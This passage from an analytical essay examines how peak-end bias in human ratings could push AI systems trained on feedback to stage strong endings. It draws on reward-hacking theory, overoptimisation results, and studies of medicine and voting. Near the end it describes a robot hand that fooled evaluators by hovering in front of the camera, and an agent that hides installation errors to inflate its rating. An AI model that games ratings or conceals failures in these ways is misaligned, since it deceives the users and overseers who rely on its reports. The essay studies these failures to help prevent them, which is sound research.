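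Wang and Huang conclude that any optimised agent will put too little effort into whatever its evaluation leaves out, which they call a structural equilibrium rather than a bug that developers can fix. The mathematics supports this claim for an agent that divides its effort optimally, but a trained system may be far from that optimum. They leave experimental tests to future work.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) examine whether a flawed rating can be safe to optimise. They call a rating *hackable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true goal. They prove that when the agent can choose from all policies, including those that act partly at random, a rating is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true goal does, or if either the rating or the true goal treats all policies as equal.

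The proof covers finite environments with Markovian rewards, so it doesn't apply directly to peak-end ratings. It should apply once the running maximum is part of the state and quality takes a finite number of values. The effort model shows the same result without the theorem, since for any w above zero, the best policy gets a higher rating than spreading effort evenly but has a lower true value.

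A second theorem by Skalse and colleagues shows that some imperfect ratings are safe if the agent has only a finite set of policies to choose from. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in the theorem but keeps the guarantee for sets of policies that are varied enough. Skalse and colleagues illustrate how much an evaluator can overlook with a robot that cleans three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning two of the rooms is unhackable, but a reward for cleaning only one is hackable, because the robot would prefer cleaning that room to cleaning the other two.

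The same reasoning applies to ten equally important steps that an agent either completes or skips. An evaluator who counts completed steps can overlook one of them without preferring an agent that completed fewer. If she overlooks two, she will prefer an agent that completed only one visible step to an agent that completed only the two hidden ones. An evaluator who remembers only the peak and the end overlooks far more than one step.

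Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable rating doesn't guarantee hacking. Under their definition, a rating is hackable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the wrong order, even if training would never produce either policy.

### When the incentive fails

An agent can't gain by saving its effort for the end if a good ending requires good work earlier on. For example, an evaluator who checks a mathematical proof won't think it ends well if its middle is wrong. Suppose that in the effort model no step can be better than the one before it, because mistakes carry over. At w = 0.5 the best policy then has a true value of 8.3 instead of 5.5. It puts 6.2 of the 10 units of effort into the first step, which becomes the peak, and 0.42 into each of the others. Most of the harm disappears, but the agent now has a reason to concentrate its effort on an impressive start.

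It helps in a similar way when the same effort improves several aspects of quality. Wang and Huang note that effort on a measured aspect can improve an unmeasured one, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that rewarding the measured task is more attractive when work on it makes the unmeasured task easier.

The incentive also weakens if the agent can't move effort between steps. If each step came with one unit of effort that the agent couldn't save for later, the best policy for any w below 1 would spend the full unit at every step, because holding back in the middle would lower the rating and gain nothing. At w = 1 the middle steps wouldn't affect the rating, so the agent would have no reason to do them well or badly.

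Some AI systems can already shift effort this way. In *Alignment in Time*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) built a scheduler that moves computing power from what they call low-impact turns to peaks and endings. Its objective includes a quality score that combines the best turn with the average of the last two. They tested it on small language models in tasks of up to eight turns. In the main eight-turn comparison, it improved quality by 14% over a simpler peak-end scheduler, at 6% higher cost.

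Shi and DiFranzo present this as a way to make agents more reliable, and part of it is, since the scheduler also detects and repairs turns that are going badly. But they don't report separate results for the turns that were given less computing power, where the effort model predicts a loss, and no people rated the results. The experiment therefore shows that a system can be designed to shift effort towards peaks and endings, but not whether training on human ratings would teach it to do so.

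Weak optimisation limits the harm too. Suppose an agent with w = 0.5 starts from even effort and moves one unit of effort to the last step, taking it equally from the other nine. Its rating rises by 20%, from 1 to 1.20, while its true value falls by only 1%, to 9.9. Nearly all of the harm comes later, as the agent pushes the rating from 1.20 to 1.80. Stopping training early could therefore avoid most of the loss, if the developer knew when to stop. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It finds that even when an objective carries little information about what people want, some version of it does some good if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

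Training often improves a system before making it worse. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender example, the true value rises and then falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which a fixed reward model stood in for human evaluators. The policy's true reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a flawed rating doesn't have to produce this curve. For example, a rating that is always too high by the same amount still ranks everything correctly.

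Whether the agent ends up worse than it began depends on how good it was initially. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as optimising a rating that correlates with the true goal under the original policy, but ending up with less true reward than that policy had. An untrained agent that wastes half its effort and spreads the rest evenly would have a true value of 7.1. Training it fully at w = 0.2 would raise this to 8.6, so the user would gain from training on a biased rating. At w = 0.5, the value would fall to 5.5. If the agent had initially wasted more than about 70% of its effort, even training at w = 0.5 would leave the user better off.

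## Does the bias survive when a reward model is fitted to the ratings?

In the effort model, the agent's reward was the evaluator's rating itself. In most training, the reward comes from a reward model fitted to the ratings, which usually scores single steps and adds up the scores. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this method. Such a model can reproduce a bias towards endings if the last step looks different from the others, but it turns a bias towards peaks into a reward for repeating them. The small examples below derive both results, but they are illustrations, not published findings.

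### Whole episodes and random clips

Suppose a robot arm picks up a part, carries it and places it. It does each step well or badly, and all three matter equally. An evaluator bases half of her rating on the last step and the other half equally on all three steps.

If she watches whole episodes, placing always comes last. Placing the part well adds 2/3 to her rating, while picking it up well and carrying it well add 1/6 each. A Markovian reward can match these ratings exactly by giving placing four times the reward of each other step. It doesn't have to represent where the episode ends, because the robot's state already identifies the last step.

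Now suppose the arm repeats the cycle without a break, and she rates three-step clips that software cuts at random. Each state comes last in a third of the clips, so doing it well is worth 2/3 in those clips and 1/6 in the others. The reward model has to give each state the same reward in every clip, and the best fit is the average, 1/3.

| State | Fair reward | Fitted to whole episodes | Fitted to random clips |
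|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Carrying | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Placing | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The bias only adds noise to the ratings when evaluators rate random clips, but it carries over fully to the policy when they rate whole episodes. If the arm has three units of effort and quality is again the square root of effort, the best policy under the whole-episode rewards spends 2.67 units on placing, which lowers the true value from 3 to 2.45.

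Averaging over many evaluators doesn't remove a bias they share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that independent errors tend to cancel as the dataset grows, but shifts in the same direction can survive. Their paper is about raters under stress and offers a hypothesis without data, but the statistical point applies to any shared habit. If a thousand evaluators all base half their rating on the ending, half of the average rating also depends on the ending, and their agreement would look like a sign of quality.

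### Longer clips give the ending more weight

Most tasks fall between these two cases, because their episodes end but evaluators see only clips. Suppose each clip has k steps, and the evaluator gives a share w of her rating to the last one. A step in the middle of a long episode comes last in one of every k clips that contain it, so on average it gets a fair reward. But the final step of the episode comes last in every clip that contains it. If the reward model can recognise that step, its fitted reward is 1 + (k − 1)w times that of a middle step. At w = 0.2, this is 2.8 times for ten-step clips, 10.8 for 50-step clips and 40.8 for 200-step clips. The first k − 1 steps of the episode never come last, so they get only 80% of a fair reward.

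Short clips also rarely include the ending. An episode of 1,000 steps contains 951 possible clips of 50 steps, and only one of them includes the final step. The model therefore has few ratings from which to learn a special reward for the ending. Longer clips increase the bias and give the model more data about it.

There are still good reasons to use longer clips. Christiano and colleagues found them more useful per clip, though less useful per frame. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) reports consistent performance when clips grew from 50 to 200 steps, which gives evaluators more context. That comparison didn't examine any bias towards endings.

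Christiano and colleagues also hid the ends of episodes from their Atari agents, so that each agent experienced one continuous game. They wanted human feedback to be the agents' only guidance. The change also leaves a less distinct ending for a biased reward to favor.

An agent can learn to rush or avoid the ending even if evaluators are unbiased. When all clips have the same length, adding one point to every step's reward doesn't change how they compare. But an agent that controls when it stops would then gain by carrying on, or by stopping early if every step lost a point instead. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, studied what happens when developers fit summed rewards to preferences that actually follow regret. The best policies stay the same if learning is perfect, but with errors the fitted reward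 can push an agent towards terminal states or away from them. An agent's hurry to finish is therefore weak evidence that its evaluators overvalued endings.

### A simulated evaluator with a short memory

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, tested a bias towards endings with simulated evaluators. Their benchmark trains agents on the choices of programmed "teachers", each with a different flaw. The "myopic" teacher prefers the clip with the higher value of

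$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t, a_t), \qquad \gamma = 0.9$$

where H is the length of the clip and r is the true reward. The last step has a weight of 1, the step before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight, and the first step has less than 1% of the weight of the last.

Lee and colleagues trained agents on two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, then measured their true reward or success rate. They report that two leading algorithms often did poorly with teachers that could give wrong answers at random, such as one that reversed 10% of its choices. They don't name the myopic teacher among the harmful ones, and they show its results only in graphs, with no number for how much it lowered the agents' performance.

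If the averaging argument is right, the harm should be small in the walking tasks. The clips came from the agent's stored experience, and one stride looks much like the next, so most states would sometimes come early in a clip and sometimes late. The teacher also never judged a whole episode. The benchmark therefore didn't test the conditions in which a bias towards endings should do the most harm, and none of its teachers gave extra weight to peaks.

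### Repeating the peak

Suppose an agent can do steady work worth 6 points a step, or a flourish worth 9 that it must follow with a recovery step worth 1. Episodes last four steps, and the evaluator is so biased towards peaks that they rate each episode only by its best step.

The agent can perform no flourish, one flourish at any of three positions, or two flourishes. A developer collects one rating for each of these five possible episodes and fits a per-step reward by least squares. The best fit gives 1.725 points to each steady step and 4.95 to each flourish with its recovery.

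| Episode | True value | Evaluator's rating | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steady steps | 24 | 6 | 6.9 |
| One flourish, one recovery, two steady steps | 22 | 9 | 8.4 |
| Two flourishes, two recoveries | 20 | 9 | 9.9 |

An agent rewarded directly with the evaluator's rating would gain nothing from a second flourish. The fitted reward increases with every flourish, so the policy repeats it and ends up with the least valuable episode. A developer who looked only for agents that stage one great moment and do little afterwards would miss this behavior.

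New ratings can partly correct the reward model's error. Once nearly every episode contains a flourish, the evaluator gives them all a 9, and the new ratings no longer favour adding a second flourish. The problem is worse when developers fit the reward model once and then train a policy against it for a long time.

The ratings in this example also don't determine how the 4.95 points split between flourish and recovery, because the two always occur together. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* notes that comparisons don't uniquely identify each step's reward, so it discourages large rewards and abrupt changes in reward over time. This smoothing could spread an inflated reward for the ending to the steps just before it.

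### Reward models with a memory

A reward model that stores only the best and the latest quality so far can represent peak-end ratings exactly while still adding up step rewards. For the peak, it gives each step the amount by which its quality exceeds the previous best, or zero if it doesn't. For the end, it gives each step the change in quality from the previous step. If an episode's three steps have qualities 3, 9 and 6, the peak rewards are 3, 6 and 0, which add up to 9, and the end rewards are 3, 6 and −3, which add up to 6. Averaging the two totals gives the peak-end score of 7.5.

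Early and colleagues built reward models from LSTMs, neural networks that update an internal memory at every step, and fitted them to one score per trajectory. In one of their five tasks, treasure earns points only after the agent has collected a key, but the recorded state shows just the agent's position. A model without memory predicted the scores with a mean squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.39 for their best overall design.

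They then trained agents on the learned rewards and let each agent read the reward model's memory. In two tasks, these agents did better than agents given the true rewards and the true hidden information. With peak-end scores, the reward model's memory could also give an agent the running maximum it needs to plan for a peak. But their labels came from programmed rules with no peak-end bias.

Kim and colleagues did use human labels. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, cite people's sensitivity to "remarkable moments" as a reason to abandon equal weights. Their model replaces the plain sum in the standard formula with

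$$\sum_t w_t\, \hat r_t$$

where the reward r̂ of a step depends on everything up to that step, and its weight w depends on the whole clip. The model learns both from people's choices. The people were the researchers themselves, who made between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per task.

On four mazes for a simulated four-legged robot, agents trained with this model scored 49 on average, compared with 20 for a Markovian reward, 24 for an LSTM and 59 for the true reward. In robot-arm tasks, the advantage over the Markovian reward was much smaller, at 75 to 73. In the maze clips that Kim and colleagues examined, the weights rose sharply at events such as a turn towards the goal or the robot flipping over. These events do matter, so the spikes don't show that the researchers were biased.

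Kim and colleagues then dropped the weights and trained the policy on r̂ alone. This might filter out some of the bias. In the robot-arm example, w could absorb the extra emphasis on placing, leaving r̂ equal for all three states. But the fit depends only on the products of weights and rewards, so r̂ could just as well absorb the emphasis. Nobody has tested which happens with ratings that favour peaks or endings. Kim and colleagues suggest that future work could use the weights in training, which would remove any protection gained by dropping them.

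They also compared their own choices with those of a script that always picked the clip with more true reward. The two sets of choices often differed, partly because the script did not account for the direction the robot was heading. Simulated evaluators like those in *B-Pref* may therefore be a poor guide to what happens with human evaluators.

No experiment seems to have trained a policy on real peak-end ratings yet. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) comes close, because it has people rate individual trajectories instead of comparing pairs. According to *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this method predicts a rating from a discounted sum of step rewards, which gives later steps less weight. If people give the ending more weight, the model can fit their ratings only by assigning even larger rewards to the states that usually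 come last.

### How optimisation magnifies a small bias

The best-known experiment on optimising an imperfect reward model is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the source of the rise and fall in true reward described earlier. The policy trained on a second model, which had learned to imitate the one standing in for human evaluators. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve that fits such results as

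$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where R is the gain in true reward and a and b are constants. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting policy. For positive b, the curve peaks at some distance and returns to zero at e, or about 2.7, times that distance. Training that goes nearly three times too far therefore loses everything it had gained.

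A common safeguard is to penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point. In the 2022 experiment, this penalty raised the policy's score from the imitation model at a given distance, but did not measurably improve the true reward. Training directly on preferences, without a reward model, doesn't solve the problem either. In the 2024 paper, the same curve fit these methods, with GPT-4's judgments standing in for the true reward.

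In these experiments, the imitation model was an imperfect copy of its evaluator. More comparisons can reduce that kind of error, so in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* the point at which true reward starts to fall depends on how many comparisons the model learned from. But more comparisons can't remove a bias that is already in the evaluator's judgments.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a bias of that kind. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief, but their mathematics covers any feature of a response. With a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the best policy gives each response y the probability

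$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where π_base is the starting policy, r is the learned reward, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. A feature becomes more common if responses that have it receive more of the exponential weight on average than responses that don't.

Suppose 10% of the starting policy's episodes are staged, and the reward model gives each of them 0.2 points more than any other episode. The share of staged episodes rises to 12% at β = 1, 45% at β = 10 and 86% at β = 20, even though the evaluators' bias is the same in all three cases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) finds a simpler version of this relationship in a model with linear rewards, where the policy's shift along a feature equals the reward's weight on that feature divided by the strength of the penalty.

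The formula also shows that a bias stays harmless if the starting policy never produces staged episodes, because there is nothing to magnify. In practice, a policy that explores during training could still come across them.

A bias that affects most comparisons may not enter the reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that, when the reward model can fit people's choices exactly, it gives a feature higher reward on average only if the average log-odds of preferring that feature are positive. Suppose evaluators choose the staged episode 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where its middle is visibly bad. The average log-odds are then about −0.09, and the reward model gives the honest episodes slightly higher reward on average. Strong reactions to bad middles could therefore offset a mild liking for good endings. If the reward model can't fit the choices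 exactly, as with a Markovian reward and peak ratings, the proof guarantees that the bias carries over to the reward only if the bias is larger than a bound that grows with the model's average error.

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For 30–40% of these prompts, publicly available reward models scored agreeing with the user higher on average than correcting them. The researchers then sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of samples grew, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The same method would work for staging, but it would need pairs of whole episodes that differ in where the high-quality parts occur.

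Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, models feedback that is systematically biased in only some contexts, and argues that a learner that knows which contexts these are can concentrate its questions there. Peak-end bias would change a comparison only when one episode has the better peak and ending but the other is better overall, so those are the pairs that would be worth checking.

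### A bias that comes from the learner

Some learning algorithms can overvalue peaks even without a biased evaluator. In *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026) had a small neural network choose between two ten-step paths. The steady path gave 2 points at every step. The peaked path gave 10 points at the third step, 6 at the last and none at the other steps. With later rewards discounted by 5% per step, the steady path is worth 16.05 points and the peaked path 12.81.

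The network learned with eligibility traces, which let a surprising reward also change the estimates for steps some distance from it. At intermediate trace lengths, it valued the peaked path above the steady one. Veselý and colleagues attribute this to the size of the updates. A large surprise changes the network's weights a lot, and because both paths share those weights, one big reward can outweigh many small ones. The effect vanished when they switched to RMSprop, an adaptive optimiser that scales down unusually large updates.

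Veselý and colleagues conclude that adaptive optimisation is a "theoretical necessity" for rational value estimates. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one network with 16 hidden units and one pair of paths. They measured only the network's estimates, and the agent chose its paths at random throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that the error would change behaviour. Many practical systems already use adaptive optimisers, including the agents in *B-Pref*.

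The result still matters for detecting the influence of peak-end ratings. An evaluator who used the peak-end rule would score the peaked path 8 and the steady path 2. If an agent trained on her ratings chose the peaked path, the cause could be her judgment or the learning algorithm. Training a second agent with the same algorithm on the true rewards would distinguish these two causes.

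## Do people who are judged in hindsight save their effort for the end?

If evaluators give endings extra weight, the people they judge have an incentive to save their effort for the end, like the agent in the effort model. Politicians are the best-studied case, because elections have known dates and governments publish yearly accounts. In medicine, researchers have tested more cleanly how much an ending matters, by improving the ending and leaving the rest alone.

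### A gentler end to a colonoscopy

*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested the idea behind the cold-water experiment on 682 outpatients. Once the colonoscope had reached its furthest point, staff opened a sealed envelope containing instructions. For half the patients, the instructions were to let the tip rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable but hurt less than the examination itself. Patients reported their pain every minute and rated the whole procedure after the sedatives had worn off.

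| | Usual ending | Gentler ending |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Worst pain (0–10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked it the worst of eight unpleasant experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The gentler ending lowered remembered discomfort by half a point, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The effect is small, but the random assignment makes it better evidence than the correlations from chatbot studies.

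Average pain predicted remembered discomfort better (r = 0.56) than worst pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33) did, so the study doesn't show that patients judged only by the peak and the end. Based on the 0.56 correlation, the slightly lower average pain in the group with the gentler ending would account for roughly 0.15 points of the 0.5-point difference. Extra weight on the ending is a plausible explanation for the rest.

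The effect on behaviour is less certain. Over a median of 5.3 years, the difference in return visits was not statistically significant. After the researchers adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and abnormal findings, the difference became significant, and the odds of returning were 41% higher than in the usual-ending group (95% confidence interval 2% to 96%). The adjustment makes sense because, by chance, the usual-ending group included more people with earlier colonoscopies and abnormal findings, who tend to return anyway. But the researchers picked those three factors because they predicted returns in the trial's own data, and the interval nearly includes zero.

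The patients had consented to the trial, but nobody told them which ending they got, and staff stayed in position so that they wouldn't notice. The gentler ending was staged, but it lengthened the procedure by only about a minute on average. It left patients with a less unpleasant memory and perhaps made them more willing to return for a test that can prevent deaths from cancer. Redelmeier and colleagues acknowledge a tension between making use of fallible memory and respecting patients' autonomy.

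I think the patients were helped, mainly because the doctors had nothing to gain from a better rating. But a policy trained on ratings would learn to add the gentle ending whether or not it helped the user, and would get no reward for telling users about it.

### Voters who mean to judge the whole term

Huber, Hill and Lenz (2012), in *Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision Making*, tested voters' judgment with games played for money. Participants received payments from an "allocator", which stood for an incumbent politician, and then chose whether to keep or replace it. The researchers told them to weigh all of its performance equally and paid them in a way that rewarded doing so. Participants still overweighted recent payments, especially if they learned of this choice only shortly beforehand. An unrelated lottery and rhetoric that drew attention to recent performance also swayed their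 choices.

The effect of advance notice suggests that people keep better track of an experience when they know they will have to judge it. Paid raters of AI systems know from the start that they will rate a conversation, but ordinary users often don't, since they may be asked for a rating only after it ends.

Healy and Lenz (2014), in *Substituting the End for the Whole*, asked why American presidential elections depend so heavily on the economy in the final year of a term. In surveys, voters said they weighed all four years roughly equally, with slightly more weight on the recent ones. In experiments, participants saw graphs of yearly economic conditions under an unnamed president and judged the economy over the whole term. Their judgments followed the last year, although they had just seen the other three.

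Healy and Lenz conclude that voters want to judge total growth but rarely see that figure, so they unknowingly use recent growth instead. When the researchers supplied total growth, the bias toward recent growth disappeared (Lenz 2014, *Voters Focus on Election Year Economic Growth*). That is hard to explain if voters had forgotten the early years or thought the last year was more informative.

Suppose incomes grow by 4%, 3%, 2% and 0% in one president's four years, and by 0%, 0%, 1% and 3% in another's. Over the full term, they rise by 9.3% under the first president and 4.0% under the second, but a voter who looks only at the last year, which is easier than adding up all four, prefers the second.

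In another version of the experiment, participants did not have to work out a total. They saw the same history either as yearly incomes or as growth rates, according to a news report quoted by sciencehabit in *How Voter Shortsightedness Skews Elections*, a post on the technology site Slashdot. An income that rises from $32,400 to $33,100 to $33,800 looks like steady progress, while its growth rate is falling slightly. Participants judged accurately when they saw incomes, but the bias returned when they saw growth rates. Those who saw incomes may still have focused on the end, because the last income figure already includes all the earlier growth. Someone who looks only at that figure and the starting point gets the right answer.

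### Two challenges to the picture of short-sighted voters

The same bias may not affect judgments about things people have lived through. In *Digging into the Pocketbook*, Healy, Persson and Snowberg (2017) matched a survey on Sweden's 2010 election to tax records of respondents' household income over the previous four years. When they repeated Healy and Lenz's experiment with Swedes, they found the same short-sightedness as in the United States. But the respondents did not give extra weight to the final year of their own income when they voted. Changes in the first year affected their votes most.

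In that first year, the government introduced its main economic policy, a large tax cut on earnings. Much of the later change in incomes came from the global recession. Voters may have been sensibly rewarding the government for what it controlled. They may also have remembered the tax cut because it was the most striking event of the term, so the result is better evidence against a bias towards endings than against a bias towards peaks. It also comes from a single election. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about experiments in which people judge an episode from a page of figures. A paid rater reading a transcript is much like the participants in those experiments, whereas someone who has used an AI system at work for a month is closer to the Swedish taxpayers.

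Voters have to combine information over time and decide whether the result is good or bad. Hart and Matthews (2023), in *Quality Control*, argue that earlier experiments cut this process short, and they ran eleven experiments that let it unfold. Participants showed a clear recency bias, but they also made reasonable use of the available information and often compared performance with a benchmark, as a voter might compare growth at home with growth in a neighbouring country. Hart and Matthews find little support for "blind retrospection", the theory that voters reward and punish governments for whatever happens to them.

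Their results weaken the claim that evaluators are foolish, but they leave the incentive in place. A voter who uses benchmarks sensibly can still give recent months too much weight, and a politician then gains by improving those months.

### Do governments time their efforts to elections?

Nordhaus (1975), in *The Political Business Cycle*, worked out what a government should do to win re-election if voters' memories fade. Early in its term, it should accept unemployment to bring inflation down. Before the election, it should stimulate the economy, because jobs appear quickly and most of the inflation arrives after the vote.

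Richard Nixon's presidency is the usual example. In 1971 and 1972 he pressed Arthur Burns, head of the Federal Reserve, for an expansionary monetary policy. He won re-election in a landslide, and critics blamed the policy for high inflation in the following years (Maclay, 2014, *Study looks for reason, solutions for voters' short-term view of economic returns*, recounting Healy and Lenz's work).

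A regular pattern is harder to find. *Political Budget Cycles in New versus Established Democracies* (Brender and Drazen, 2005) notes that studies, especially of developed economies, give little evidence that economic activity rises before elections. But an economics textbook by Cowen and Tabarrok reports that over 60 years, a period with only 15 presidential elections, Americans' disposable income grew by an average of 3.01% in election years and 1.79% in other years. Both can be true, because disposable income depends on taxes and benefits, which a government can change much more easily than output.

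Budgets are better evidence, since governments control them directly. Brender and Drazen studied 68 democracies between 1960 and 2001, comparing each country's budget in election years with its budget in other years and adjusting for things like income, trade and the state of the economy. They counted a democracy as new if it began holding competitive elections during that period.

| | Countries | Rise in the deficit in an election year (% of GDP) |
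|---|---|---|
| All democracies | 68 | 0.35 |
| New democracies | 36 | 0.87 |
| Established democracies | 32 | 0.11 (not significant) |

In new democracies, most of the rise came from higher spending. For established democracies, the standard error is 0.135, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a rise of nearly 0.4% of GDP, but not with a rise as large as the average in new democracies.

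The contrast is informative because voters in established democracies also seem to give the election year too much weight. Brender and Drazen suggest that these voters have enough experience and information to recognise a pre-election spending spree, and that they punish it. Politicians who expect this don't raise spending before an election. In new democracies, voters have had less practice, and the institutions and media that would expose the manipulation are still developing. In a later review, Drazen also considers how election-year spending might be related to the fragility of new democracies.

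If this explanation is right, a bias towards endings leads to manipulation mainly when evaluators can't see how the good ending came about. Other differences between the two groups of countries could explain the result, such as stronger legislatures that limit a president's spending.

Even where spending rises before elections, voters may not be biased. Hanusch and Keefer describe theories in which politicians' competence changes over time, so recent performance is the best guide to how they will govern next. Rational voters then give it more weight, and every incumbent has a reason to look competent just before the vote. This reason for favoring recent performance is weaker for AI, because a policy's underlying ability normally stays the same during a conversation. Its last answer is therefore no better evidence of that ability than an equally difficult earlier one.

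### From politicians to trained policies

An AI policy doesn't have to foresee its evaluators' bias and plan for it, as a politician does with voters. Elections can also favour manipulation without planning. Healy and Lenz worry that short-sighted voters will elect the best manipulators of the economy instead of the best leaders. However, Lenz points out that whether the economy rises or falls in a given year is mostly chance, so elections often select for luck. Luck largely averages out over thousands of rated episodes, so AI training can favour the habits that raise ratings.

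Politicians also control much less of what voters see. No government can reliably produce growth in a chosen quarter, whereas a chatbot chooses every word of its last message. The failure to find regular growth cycles is therefore weak evidence that AI policies wouldn't exploit endings. The finding on budgets in established democracies is more reassuring, but the protection seems to depend on journalists, rival parties and voters who know what to look for. A chatbot usually has no opponent who reads the middle of the conversation and tells the user what went wrong. When evaluators compare two answers, the competing answer often comes from the same policy and may have the same weakness.

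The largest difference is the number of attempts. An American president can run for re-election only once, so no president can learn from personal experience whether a slightly better final year wins votes. If evaluators prefer a staged episode to an evenly good one 55% of the time, about 800 comparisons would usually be enough to detect that preference. That is slightly fewer than Christiano and colleagues used to train their robot to backflip. Whole conversations take longer to judge than short clips, but a company with millions of users could still gather that many comparisons quickly.

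## Has training on human feedback taught systems to look better than they are?

One of the earliest experiments with human feedback produced a policy that fooled its evaluators. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing the work of Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand instead learned to hover between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping the object.

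The trick worked because the evaluators were comparing flat video clips. From the camera, a hand holding an object looks much the same as a hand floating in front of it, so the two get similar ratings. A policy that explores at random will also usually find hovering first, because the hand only has to reach some point on the line between camera and object, whereas a grasp needs contact, the right angle and enough force.

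The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. The post gives no figures for how often the trick appeared or how many evaluators it fooled. The hand's trick depended on the camera angle, not on the timing of events in the clip.

### When the evaluator has to guess

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turn the robot hand's situation into a general theory. Their evaluator sees only part of what happened, such as a log file, and forms a belief about the rest. She then rates the episode by the return she expects given that belief:

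$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid o(s))}\big[G(s')\big]$$

Here s is the actual trajectory, o(s) is what the evaluator sees of it, B is her belief about which trajectories could have produced what she sees, and G is the true return. If developers train on her choices as though she had seen everything, the policy that scores best in training is the one with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$, the return the episodes appear to have.

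Lang and colleagues measure how far the evaluator overestimates each trajectory ($G_{\text{obs}} - G$, or zero if that is negative) and how far she underestimates it (the reverse). They then define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy, usually the truly best one:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy increases the average overestimate and also has a higher apparent return.
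- *Overjustification*: the policy reduces the average underestimate but has a lower true return.

As with staging, neither requires any intent.

In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its chips. Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns 10. The CUDA installation fails half the time, which loses the agent 5 points, or 6 if it suppressed the error message. When CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent never tried to install it or that it tried, failed and hid the error.

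A failure that appears in the log has a return of 1 − 5 = −4, and the evaluator rates it correctly. A hidden failure has a true return of 1 − 6 = −5. But the evaluator sees no record of an attempt, so she averages the returns for never trying (1) and for failing and hiding it (−5), which gives −2. Hiding the error therefore raises her rating by two points even though it makes the episode one point worse.

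| After installing the drivers, the agent | True average return | Apparent average return |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on her choices therefore favours hiding errors. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimate of 1.5 points. With these numbers, suspicion stops the evaluator from rewarding hidden errors only if she believes that more than five in six silent logs conceal a failure.

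An evaluator who is too suspicious causes the opposite problem, called overjustification. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers and collect 1 point. If the evaluator thinks 90% of silent logs hide a failure, stopping appears to be worth −4.4 points. Trying CUDA with full logging is worth −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly, so training favours the attempt even though it will probably fail. The agent then scores 3.5 points less on average than if it had stopped.

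Lang and colleagues prove that if each state always produces the same observation, a policy that is best by apparent return but not by true return must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with any truly best policy that training would have passed over. When they trained policies with a simulated evaluator, the results matched the predictions in the CUDA example.

### When the true return can be recovered

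A developer who knows what the evaluator believes can try to correct for it. Lang and colleagues show exactly when this works. Write Γ for the operation that adds up step rewards into returns, and B for the operation that turns true returns into the returns the evaluator expects. With unlimited comparisons, her choices determine the true return, apart from a constant that doesn't affect behaviour, if and only if

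$$\ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma = \{0\}$$

Any change to the step rewards that alters the returns of some trajectories must also change the return the evaluator expects for at least one thing she could see. Otherwise, she would make the same choices under both sets of rewards, and no one could tell them apart, however much data they had.

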